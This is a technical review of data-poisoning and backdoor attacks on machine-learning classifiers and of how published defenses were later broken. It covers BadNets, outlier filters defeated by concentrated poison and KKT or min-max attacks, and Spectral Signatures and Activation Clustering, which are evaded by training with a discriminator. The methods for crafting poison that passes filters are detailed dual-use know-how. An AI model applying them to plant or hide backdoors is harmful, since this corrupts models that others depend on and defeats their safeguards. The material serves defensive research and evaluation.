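# Poisoning and backdoor defenses broken after publication: the record, and how it compares with adversarial-example defenses

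## Poisoning, backdoors and what it means to break a defense

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs such as photographs or emails into classes. A classifier learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit a large set of labeled examples. Anyone who can add to that set or alter part of it has some influence over the finished model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists a few real-world cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and the company took it down within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt the training of Gmail's spam filter.

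Researchers have proposed many defenses. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers test such defenses, covers 183 papers on backdoors alone. A typical defense paper tests its defense against some known attacks and reports that they no longer work. Some of these defenses later failed when another team designed an attack specifically to defeat them. Others turned out to work less well than reported even when no one was trying to get around them.

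### Three forms of poisoning

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, divide poisoning by what the attacker wants.

Indiscriminate poisoning raises a model's error across ordinary inputs. In an early example recounted by NIST, attackers filled spam messages with long runs of words from normal mail. The filter learned to distrust those words and began to block legitimate messages. Large neural networks are harder to spoil this way. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), standard training seems quite robust to malicious additions, and strong attacks have been difficult to find. The damage is also hard to hide, since it shows up in any routine accuracy check.

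Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify one particular photograph of a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes a method in which the attacker slightly alters the pixels in photographs of speed-limit signs to bring their latent representations close to that of the stop sign. A latent representation is the vector of internal activations that a network computes for an input, usually taken from the layer before the output. The altered photographs still look like speed-limit signs to a person and still carry the right label, which makes this a clean-label attack. A network trained on them tends to classify anything in that region of its latent space as a speed-limit sign, including the stop sign. The method works best when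 the victim starts from a pretrained network and retrains only the last part.

Backdoor poisoning plants a hidden behavior, the backdoor, that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is still the standard example. It used MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, brightened that pixel in each copy, gave the copies a wrong label and trained a network on the originals and copies together. They repeated this for all 90 pairings of a digit with a wrong label. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network output the attacker's chosen label for at least 99.9% of digits with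 the bright pixel. In a second experiment, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and a backdoored network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Two measures describe such a result. The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary, untampered inputs. In the digit example the attack success rate is close to 100% and clean accuracy hardly moves, so a user who checks the network only on clean test images will accept it. (For indiscriminate poisoning the fall in clean accuracy is itself the attacker's success.)

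A defense needs both a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy, because anyone can bring the attack success rate to zero by making the model useless. Authors often report only one of the two. In Abad and colleagues' sample, about 65% of the defenses at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences had a reported attack success rate, but only about 48% and 39%, respectively, had a reported clean accuracy.

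### What the attacker controls, and where defenses act

Whether a defense works depends on the attacker it faces. A threat model specifies what that attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one there is often no experiment that could prove the defense wrong. Their guide concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters to fool a model after training, but the same reasoning applies to poisoning and backdoors.

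For poisoning, the most important assumption is how much the attacker controls. A data-only attacker controls some of the training examples, and the victim does the training. A training-control attacker also runs or alters the training and hands over the finished model. Gu and colleagues assumed a training-control attacker. Their victim pays someone else to train a network, and in some of the digit runs they changed the training settings to make the attack work. A data-only attacker can use the same lit pixel, but the attack then works only if the model learns to respond to it during the victim's own training.

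Defenses differ in when they step in, and so in what the defender needs to have at hand.

| Stage | What the defender does | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering data before training | Removes examples that look unlike the rest, such as those far from the average of their class | The training data |
| Changing the training | Limits how far a few examples can sway the result, for instance by training many models on separate slices of the data and letting them vote | The data and control of the training |
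| Inspecting or repairing the trained model | Searches for a small pattern that pushes every input into one class, which is probably a trigger; removes the units that respond to it, or trains the model further on clean data | Usually the model's parameters, often some clean data |
| Screening inputs | Tests each input during use, for instance by blending other images into it and checking whether the answer stays suspiciously constant | In some versions, only the model's answers |

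Cinà and colleagues count six classes where the table has four, because they list inspection, repair and trigger reconstruction separately. In the review by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of the defenses act on the trained model and 33% act during training, while filters that act only before training are rare. The classes overlap. Spectral Signatures, a well-known filter, trains a network on the suspect data and then uses its latent representations to find the poison. Cinà and colleagues classify it as data filtering, while Abad and colleagues place it among the defenses that act during training.

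The stage at which a defense acts also limits which attacks it can address. Filtering the training data does little for a customer who receives a finished model from the attacker. Screening inputs cannot reveal indiscriminate poisoning, because the inputs the model gets wrong are ordinary.

### Why a static test says little

A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is complete, with full knowledge of how the defense works and limited only by the threat model. The demand for adaptive tests comes from research on adversarial examples. Only about 58% of the backdoor defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed meet that demand.

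In a toy example, the model is the average of its training data, which starts as 100 clean points on a line, all within 2 units of zero and averaging zero. An attacker adds three points at 5, which raises the average to about 0.15. The defender then adds a filter that drops every point more than 3 units from the average. The three poisoned points are almost 5 units away, so the filter removes them all and the average returns to zero, a perfect result for the defense on this test.

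The attacker then reads about the filter and puts the three points at 2.9. All of them pass, and the average moves to about 0.08, which is 58% of the damage done with no defense. If the attacker can insert six points instead of three, the damage is larger than in the original attack. The filter still has some value, since it limits how far each poisoned point can move the average. But it stopped the attack completely in the static test only because the poisoned points were at 5, and the attacker had no reason to keep them there.

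Real filters of this kind measure the distance from each example to the center of its class, in many dimensions. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested one such filter and four others in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They saw the same pattern, in which the attacks they took from earlier work failed and attacks designed around the filters got through. They warned that defenses tested only against basic attacks may give "a false sense of security."

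Carlini and colleagues argue that a defense should withstand attackers who know how it works, even if real attackers might not know which defense they face. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a small, replaceable secret is public. They consider static tests necessary but of very limited use. Static attacks are also often weaker than they could be, even without adapting to the defense. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models, found that many defenses had been tested only against poison chosen at random or by simple rules, and that such tests can drastically understate how vulnerable a model is.

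### The attacker's problem in one formula

Behind all three forms of poisoning lies the same problem. The attacker chooses the poison, the victim trains on it, and the attacker cares only about the model that comes out:

$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; G(\theta^{*}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D_c \cup D_p,\ \theta)$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean data and $D_p$ is the poison. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains every poison the threat model allows, which might be limited to 3% of the data or to correctly labeled images. On the right, the victim picks the parameters $\theta^{*}$ that minimize the training loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of how badly the model fits its examples. On the left, the attacker picks the poison that maximizes $G$, the attacker's gain from the resulting model. The problem is called "two-level" or "bilevel" because one optimization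 is nested inside the other.

The three forms differ only in $G$. For indiscriminate poisoning, $G$ is the model's loss on clean data outside the training set, as in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026). For targeted poisoning, it measures how strongly the model predicts the attacker's answer on the chosen inputs. For a backdoor, it measures this on triggered inputs and also rewards low error on clean inputs, so that the victim doesn't notice the attack.

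The formula also gives an exact distinction between static and adaptive attacks. Koh and colleagues write the filter into the victim's half of the problem, so the victim trains only on examples that the filter keeps. An adaptive attacker solves this version, while a static attacker solves the one above, which has no filter.

Solving either version takes far more computation than altering a single test input, because every change to the poison changes the model and in principle requires retraining it, while altering a test input leaves the model fixed. The procedure in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) resets and retrains the model each time it updates the poison. Even choosing which examples to poison took about 76 hours of GPU time on one small benchmark in *Pick Your Poison*. Attackers therefore use shortcuts. Gu and colleagues, for example, picked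 the lit pixel in the corner by hand.

### Three outcomes that papers run together

When a later paper announces that a defense fails, it may mean any of three things, and they call for different conclusions.

A defense is broken in the strict sense when an attack that stays within the defense's own threat model undoes most of the protection claimed for it. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) aimed for such a break in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They targeted filters that, like Spectral Signatures, rely on poisoned and clean examples forming separate clusters in the latent representations. These filters are meant for people who train their own models on data they do not trust, so Qi and colleagues allowed themselves to change a small part of the data and nothing else.

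A defense may also fall only to a stronger attacker than its authors had claimed to stop. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, attacked Spectral Signatures. On a standard dataset of small photographs, the filter cut the success rate of a static attack to 1.5%, while their own attack still succeeded 97.3% of the time. But their attacker controlled the training and used that control to make the network represent triggered and clean inputs alike, which someone who can only add bad examples to a dataset cannot do. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack from outside the stated threat model can be important research, but it "is not a break of the defense." This rule lets authors make a defense nearly unbreakable by claiming very little, but it does separate whether the claim held from whether it was worth much.

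The remaining possibility is that a defense can do worse on new data or a new type of network than it did in the original paper, even if the attacker doesn't adapt to it. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with published defenses and five existing attacks, none of them adapted to the defenses. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only one defense both stopped the attacks and kept the model usable. The others either let the backdoor through or destroyed the model's accuracy. In another test, the early attack of Gu and colleagues still succeeded 93.8% of the time against a defense published years later. A result like this is a good reason not to deploy a defense, but it doesn't show how the defense would fare against an attacker who knows about it, even in the setting where it works.

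The seven cases below use three grades: broken within the defense's own threat model, beaten only by a stronger attacker, or weaker than reported even against an attack not adapted to the defense. Each grade applies to one defense against one attack, so a defense can have several. Spectral Signatures, for example, is graded once against Tan and Shokri's attack and again against the later attack by Qi and colleagues.

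## Case 1: Outlier filters for spam and sentiment classifiers

Anyone who trains a spam classifier on strangers' emails can try to remove the suspicious ones first, which is called data sanitization. The filter scores each example by how unusual it looks and drops those with the highest scores, on the assumption that poisoned examples must differ from ordinary data to do damage.

The classifiers in this case are linear. A linear spam classifier turns an email into a list of numbers $x$, such as how often each word occurs, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results. It labels the email spam ($y=+1$) if the total, $\theta^\top x$, is positive and ordinary mail ($y=-1$) if it is negative. Most of the experiments use a support vector machine (SVM), which picks the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average hinge loss, $\ell(\theta;x,y)=\max(0,\,1-y\,\theta^\top x)$, plus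 a penalty on large weights called regularization. The hinge loss is zero for an example well on the correct side of the boundary and grows without limit as an example moves farther onto the wrong side.

Koh and colleagues tested five filters, which differ only in the score. In the table, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the centers (averages) of the two classes, and $\mu_y$ is the center of the class an example is labeled with.

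| Filter | Score | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere, or L2 | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert_2$ | Points far from their class center in any direction |
| Slab | $\lvert(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top(x-\mu_y)\rvert$ | Points far from their class center along the line between the centers |
| Loss | $\ell(\theta_0;x,y)$, with $\theta_0$ trained on all the data, unfiltered | Points that a first model fits badly |
| Singular-value decomposition (SVD) | $\lVert(I-VV^\top)x\rVert_2$, where the columns of $V$ are the main directions of the data | Points that stick out of those directions |
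| Nearest neighbors | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | Isolated points |

All five work on the features the classifier itself uses, unlike the filters in Case 2, which use a network's latent representations.

### What the 2017 certificates covered

The attack on these filters came from three researchers who had earlier tried to prove that two of them work. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, combined the sphere and slab filters and computed a ceiling on the damage from every possible attack at once. Let $\epsilon$ be the number of poisoned points as a fraction of the $n$ clean ones, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of points that pass the filters. The ceiling is

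$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big[\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)\;+\;\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big]$$

For any given weights, an attacker does the most damage by putting all the poison on the permitted point with the highest loss, and the second term is the loss this adds. The defender trains the model to minimize the total loss on clean and poisoned data, and the loss on the clean data can't exceed that total. The algorithm alternates between finding the worst permitted point and adjusting the weights to account for it. The lowest upper bound it reaches is the certificate, and the points it finds make up a real attack.

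The certificate assumes that loss on new data is close to loss on the training data and that the filters don't discard clean points the model needs. Computing it also requires clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore offered it as a way to assess a defense during design, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

They began with idealized filters that use the true class centers, which a real defender wouldn't know. On two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish), no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The certified upper bounds on the error were 7% and 10%.

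The two text datasets, IMDB and Enron, were much easier to attack than the images. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% even with the idealized filters. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the number of features. The reviews contain almost 90,000 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to the sentiment, which gives an attacker many ways to construct poisoned examples that stay inside the region the filters permit.

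Realistic filters, which compute the centers from data that may already contain poison, did even worse. The image datasets remained safe with up to 5% poison. With 30%, the attack shifted the centers and rotated the slab, and the error reached 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish.

The sphere and slab filters' weakness on text was therefore public from the start. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) excluded them from its comparison as not viable, citing the IMDB result.

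### A poisoned point that passes

A small example shows how a point can pass the filters and still do a lot of damage. The training set has 300 clean points in two dimensions, 50 at each of six places. The positive class sits at $(-5,-1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(7,1)$, and the negative class at $(-7,-1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(5,1)$. The classes form two long parallel rows, with centers at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. An SVM with a boundary through the origin and very little regularization learns the weights $(1,-6)$. It scores every positive point $+1$ and every negative point $-1$, so it classifies them all correctly.

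The attacker adds nine copies of the point $(1,6)$, labeled positive, which is 3% of the clean data.

The poison lies 6 units from the center of its class. The clean points at the ends of the row lie $\sqrt{37}\approx 6.08$ units away, so any sphere wide enough to keep them also keeps the poison. The slab filter measures only horizontal distance, because the line between the centers is horizontal. The poison is directly above its center, so it scores 0 and counts as one of the most typical points in the class. The clean points at the ends of the row score 12.

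The classifier, however, weights the vertical direction six times as heavily as the horizontal one. It gives the poison a score of $1-36=-35$, which is a loss of 36 per copy and 324 for all nine. The lowest total loss is at the weights $(5/41,\,6/41)$, which fit the poison perfectly and incur a loss of about 263 on the clean points, so training the SVM produces those weights. The boundary, which used to rise gently from left to right, now falls steeply. This misclassifies the positive points at $(-5,-1)$ and the negative points at $(5,1)$, raising the error from zero to one third.

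Recomputing the centers with the poison included doesn't help, since the positive center moves by only about a third of a unit. The nearest-neighbor filter misses the poison because each poisoned point has eight other copies at distance zero. The loss filter makes things worse. It first trains a model on all the data, and that model fits the poison with zero loss. The clean points the model gets wrong have the highest losses, so the filter removes them instead.

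The attack is this effective because a few points with a huge loss can outweigh many points with a small one. Koh and colleagues note that if training could minimize the number of errors directly, an attacker with a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data could add at most $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ to the training error, or about 3 percentage points here. SVMs use the hinge loss because minimizing errors directly is computationally hard.

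### How the attacks get past all five filters

To build their attacks, Koh and colleagues take the two-level problem described earlier and move the filters to the attacker's half, as a limit on where poison may go:

$$\max_{D_p\subseteq\mathcal{F}}\;L(\hat\theta;D_{\text{test}})\quad\text{where}\quad\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}L(\theta;D_c\cup D_p),\qquad |D_p|=\epsilon\,|D_c|$$

Here $L$ is the average loss, which includes the regularization penalty during training. The permitted region $\mathcal{F}$ is computed from the clean data alone, because 3% poison hardly moves the class centers. Updating the region as the poison changed raised the error on Enron by only a few percentage points.

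This gets past the sphere and slab filters, which depend on little more than the centers. The other three filters are more sensitive to individual points, but concentrating the poison at very few locations evades them. Points in a cluster of identical copies have close neighbors. The cluster also pulls the main directions of the data toward itself, which lowers its SVD score, and its combined weight in training pushes the model to fit it more closely, which lowers its loss.

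Koh and colleagues prove that poison placed at just two distinct points, one per class, can produce any SVM or logistic regression model that more varied poison could, provided the permitted region for each class is convex. A region is convex if the average of any permitted points is also permitted. The result holds because training stops where all the examples' pulls on the weights cancel out. In an SVM, every badly fitted example pulls in proportion to its features, so only the total pull of the poison matters. An attacker can therefore replace several such points with copies of their average and get the same model.

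A defender could delete exact duplicates, but an attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise. Word counts in text data must be whole numbers, so Koh and colleagues round fractional counts up or down at random. Rounding spreads out the poisoned points, so the attack then repeats each rounded point two or three times to concentrate the poison again.

That leaves the two-level problem itself, which is too hard to solve exactly. The paper has three ways of approximating it.

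**Influence functions.** These are a statistical tool for estimating how a trained model would respond to a small change in one training point, without retraining it. The attack moves a poisoned point $\tilde x$ in the direction that raises the test loss fastest, then returns it to the nearest position that passes the filters, and repeats. The direction is

$$\nabla_{\tilde x}L=-\,g^\top H^{-1}M$$

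The factors apply from right to left. The matrix $M$ gives the change in the gradient of the point's loss with respect to the weights as the point moves. $H^{-1}$, the inverse of the training loss's curvature matrix, converts that change into a shift in the trained weights. The vector $g$, the gradient of the test loss, converts the shift into a change in test loss.

**KKT conditions.** Here the attacker chooses the bad model first and then looks for poison that produces it. To find a suitable target, Koh and colleagues add mislabeled test examples to the clean data and train on the mixture. The resulting "decoy" weights do badly on the test set but still fit the clean training data fairly well, so a small amount of poison might be enough to reach them. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions describe what must hold at the optimum of a problem like this. In this case all the pulls must cancel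 at the decoy weights:

$$g_c+\epsilon_+\nabla\ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}};\tilde x_+,+1)+\epsilon_-\nabla\ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}};\tilde x_-,-1)+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{decoy}}=0$$

The term $g_c$ is the average gradient of the loss on the clean data, $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ are the shares of poison in each class, and $\lambda$ is the strength of regularization. The attack searches for the two points that bring the left side of the equation as close to zero as possible. It doesn't have to reach zero, since aiming for a very bad model and falling short sometimes did more damage than reaching a less harmful one.

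**Minimax duality.** The third attack reuses the 2017 certificate, whose algorithm already collects the permitted points with the highest loss. Those points have an obvious weakness: if the final model still fits them badly, the loss filter removes them. The improved version chooses each point by

$$\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\;\ell(\theta;x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}};x,y)\le\tau$$

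Each poison point must have a high loss under the current weights but a low loss, at most $\tau$, under the decoy weights. Adding such points pulls the model toward the decoy, and once the model gets close, the poison no longer has a high loss.

The choice of approximation greatly affects how long an attack takes. To reach 17% error on Enron, the KKT attack took 27 seconds and the influence attack took 286 minutes.

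### What 3% poison did

The main experiments used Enron and IMDB, the two text datasets that had looked vulnerable in 2017. The attacker could add up to 3% poison, about 124 emails for Enron or 750 reviews for IMDB, and knew the clean training data, the test set, the training method and the filters. Koh and colleagues ran the five filters separately, each removing the highest-scoring 5% of each class, and scored each attack by the lowest error it caused against any of them.

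| Attack | Enron error (3% without poison) | IMDB error (12% without poison) | Enron error, test set unknown to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 10.9% |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 19.0% |

Older attacks were much less effective. A standard gradient attack, which spreads out its poisoned points, reached at most about 11% on Enron because the loss and SVD filters caught many of those points. The min-max attack without decoy weights reached only 10.0% against the loss filter. An attack that only flips labels added 2 percentage points, even when the sphere filter was the only defense.

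Koh and colleagues describe the existing attacks as defeated. That is fair as a comparison, but it slightly overstates how well the filters worked, since an error of 10% is still more than three times the clean rate. The older attacks also had help, because the tested versions kept their points inside the regions permitted by the sphere and slab filters or, for label flipping, by the sphere filter. Koh and colleagues say that without this restriction, the filters would have trivially caught the gradient attack's points.

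The five filters differ greatly in usefulness. According to the 2018 version by Koh and colleagues, the sphere filter is essential because without a limit on distance, an attacker can change the model arbitrarily. The slab filter reduced the attacker's result by a few points on every dataset where they tested the influence attack. The loss filter did the same on Enron, where rounding the word counts sometimes gave a poisoned email an unexpectedly high loss. The nearest-neighbor and SVD filters contributed almost nothing, and the new attacks would have been just as effective if the attacker had ignored those two filters.

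The damage also depended on the data. On the full set of ten handwritten digits, the min-max attack raised the error from 7.5% to 15.2% against the sphere filter and to 13.7% against the loss filter. The influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% but barely affected MNIST-1-7, in line with the certificates. The filters in these experiments were fairly lenient, dropping 5% of the clean data, while Steinhardt and colleagues had illustrated theirs with thresholds that drop 30%. Thresholds that strict limit the attacker more but also discard a lot of good data.

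### Attackers who know less

An attacker who knows the exact test set has an unusual advantage, and the last column of the table shows how much it matters. When Koh and colleagues optimized the attacks against the clean training data instead, the influence attack lost almost half of its effect, but the min-max attack still raised the error on Enron to more than six times the clean rate.

They also changed the defender's training without telling the attacker. When the defender used a tenth of the regularization the attacker expected, the influence attack fell below 10% error against the sphere filter, while the min-max attack still reached 22%. All three attacks also remained effective after a switch from hinge to logistic loss and after a switch to a quick single pass through the data, except that the loss filter cut the damage considerably in both cases. The attacker has to predict which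 model that filter will use to score the poison, and a wrong guess exposes some of it. This gives a defender a modest reason to prefer the loss filter, but only as long as the attacker guesses wrong.

### How the case grades, and what came after

On Enron and IMDB, these filters are broken within their own threat model. The attacker only adds data, in small amounts, and Steinhardt and colleagues had already assumed an attacker who knows the clean training data and the defender's algorithm. Some attacks also use knowledge of the test set, which goes beyond that assumption, but the attacks that don't are strong enough to justify the same grade.

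The sphere and slab filters came with a more limited claim, because the researchers who certified them on images had reported that they failed on text, and the certificates for small amounts of poison still hold. The loss, SVD and nearest-neighbor filters were generic versions built to represent common approaches, so the grade applies to the approach more than to any one team's product. Koh and colleagues leave open whether their attacks stay effective against neural networks, since training a network doesn't reliably find the single best set of weights that the attacks are designed around.

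Later authors mostly accepted the result. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) states that stronger attacks can "easily" break filters that rely on poison lying far from clean data, and cites Koh and colleagues among others. The one real disagreement is about regularization. Koh and colleagues found that more regularization generally made the damage worse when the sphere filter was in use, even though regularization might be expected to help because it limits the influence of any single example. A heavily regularized model has trouble fitting both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data less well. They acknowledge that Demontis and colleagues had found the opposite in 2019, on image classifiers with no filter and few training examples.

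*Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) also takes the opposing view. It argues that experiments which fix the amount of regularization in advance are misleading and often too pessimistic, because a real defender would choose it after seeing the poisoned data. A follow-up, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), found that regularization significantly reduces the damage when the defender tunes it on a small set of trusted examples. The defenders in the filter experiments had no trusted examples, so this result mainly offers a defense to those who do, rather than rebutting the experiments. The trusted set is also a new target, since an attacker who poisons it can undermine the tuning.

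In 2018 it was still an open question why some datasets resist poisoning and others don't. Koh and colleagues guessed that text is easier to attack because it has more features and less clearly separated classes. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved something close to this for idealized bell-shaped data. They showed that linear classifiers resist poisoning when the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the set of permitted poison points is small. A filter can do little about the first two conditions, but it can shrink the set of permitted points.

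*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) reports similarly mixed results for models that update as new data arrive, with filters built from a clean starting set. Under some conditions, no amount of poison can steer the model to the attacker's target, but under others the attacker can get it as close as desired, and the number of poisoned points needed grows only slowly as the attacker demands a closer match.

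A more promising filter, *Sever* (2018), had appeared a few months before the attacks. It trains the model, removes the points whose pull on the weights is abnormal, and repeats. It comes with a proof of robustness, provided the clean data don't contain too many extreme values. On Enron with 1% outliers, its error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for simpler filters, but this was still more than double the 3% error without outliers. Koh and colleagues considered Sever promising and suggested attacking it directly to find out how robust it is.

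## Case 2: Backdoor filters that look for separate clusters inside the network

The filters in Case 1 compare emails by their word counts. Comparing photographs pixel by pixel reveals little about which ones contain a trigger, because a trigger may change only one pixel, while two ordinary pictures of birds differ in almost all of them. The four filters in this case therefore compare images by a network's latent representations. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records its representation of every training image, removes the images that seem to form a separate group within their class, and trains again on the rest.

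These filters work only if poisoned and clean examples with the same label separate in the network's latent representations, which Qi and colleagues call the latent separability assumption. The assumption is reasonable. If an attacker marks pictures of planes and labels them "bird", the network can recognize real birds by their shape, but it has to use the mark to classify the planes as birds.

### The two filters of 2018

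Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, examined one label at a time. Their filter, Spectral Signatures, takes the latent representations $r_i$ of all images with that label, subtracts their average $\bar r$, and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. It then scores each image by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

$$\tau_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

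The filter drops the images with the highest scores. The number it drops is 1.5 times the defender's upper estimate of how many images are poisoned. It repeats this for every label because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose.

The poison should show up in direction $v$ because it adds variance of its own. Let $\epsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, and $\Delta$ the gap between the average clean and the average poisoned representation. The covariance matrix, which records how much the class varies in every direction, is then

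$$\Sigma=(1-\epsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+\epsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}}+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term is extra variance along the line between the two groups. If it is large enough, that line nearly coincides with $v$. Tran and colleagues prove that a cutoff on the score separates the groups almost perfectly when $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ge 6\sigma^2/\epsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. This guarantee requires a larger gap when there is less poison, about $11\sigma$ with 5% poison and $24\sigma$ with 1%. The filter may also succeed with a smaller gap, but several of the later failures involve small amounts of poison.

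The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training images in each. The triggers were single pixels and small X or L shapes. With 500 poisoned images, the filter left at most 7 of them in the data. With 250, it left more in a few cases, up to 57, but the attack success rate after retraining was still within a percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same method could not detect the poison when applied directly to the pixels.

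Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed Activation Clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. For each class, the method compresses the network's representation of each example to about ten numbers, then splits the examples into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Because k-means returns two groups whether or not any examples are poisoned, the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. The most reliable method was to train a new network without the suspect group and have it classify that group. If the new network gives most of the examples their original label, they are probably clean. If it mostly assigns them to some other class, the attacker probably took them from that class.

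On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clustering put 99.97% of examples in the right group. It made no mistakes on traffic signs, where the trigger was a sticker, or on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end.

Both papers assume an attacker who can poison the training data but doesn't control the network's architecture or training. Neither paper tested an attack designed to evade its filter, though Chen and colleagues considered the possibility. Such an attacker would have to create poisoned examples whose representations resemble those of the target class. Chen and colleagues saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense in the same threat model" and called for further work.

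### An attacker who trains the network

Tan and Shokri got around this difficulty by letting the attacker train the network. Their attack adds a second, smaller network, the discriminator $D$, which looks at a latent representation $H(x)$ and guesses whether the input had a trigger. The main network trains to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D\big(D(H(x)),\,B(x)\big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, with triggered images labeled as the attacker wants. In the second, $B(x)$ is 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for clean ones, and $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the discriminator's loss. Because of the minus sign, the main network's total loss falls when the discriminator's loss rises, while the discriminator is trained to minimize its own loss. This training makes the representations of triggered and clean images more alike, which removes the difference the filters depend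 on.

The trigger was a white square in the corner of 5% of the training images. The tests used VGG and DenseNet networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining.

| Network and data | Spectral Signatures, static attack | Spectral Signatures, with discriminator | Activation Clustering, static attack | Activation Clustering, with discriminator |
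|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 97.3% | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.3% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 74.3% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.0% | 89.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% |

Spectral Signatures did little better than chance against this attack. On CIFAR-10 with VGG, it removed about 46% of the images in the target class and left 47% of the poison, whereas removing the same number of images at random would have left about 54%. On the traffic signs, it did worse than random removal. Activation Clustering also failed, even though Tan and Shokri helped the defender by always discarding the group with more poison.

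They also attacked a repair method that prunes suspicious units from the trained network, a type covered in Case 3. Pruning could still remove the backdoor from the VGG network on CIFAR-10, but only by cutting accuracy to about 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

These results show that a network can hold a working backdoor without separate clusters. Both filters get the grade "beaten only by a stronger attacker" because they were run on the attacker's own network. The first step of both methods is to train a network on the suspect data, and a defender who did so would presumably have faced only the static attack, which both filters stop. The stronger attack matters more to someone who receives a finished model along with its training data and skips that step.

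### Source-specific triggers and SCAn

Other attacks got past the 2018 filters without any control over training. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label attack whose poisoned images don't visibly contain the trigger. It reports a test of Spectral Signatures on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The filter flagged 135 images per class, and in most tests none of them was poisoned. A random selection of that size would have included about 17 poisoned images. The representations of the poisoned images lay among those of the target class, so they were not outliers.

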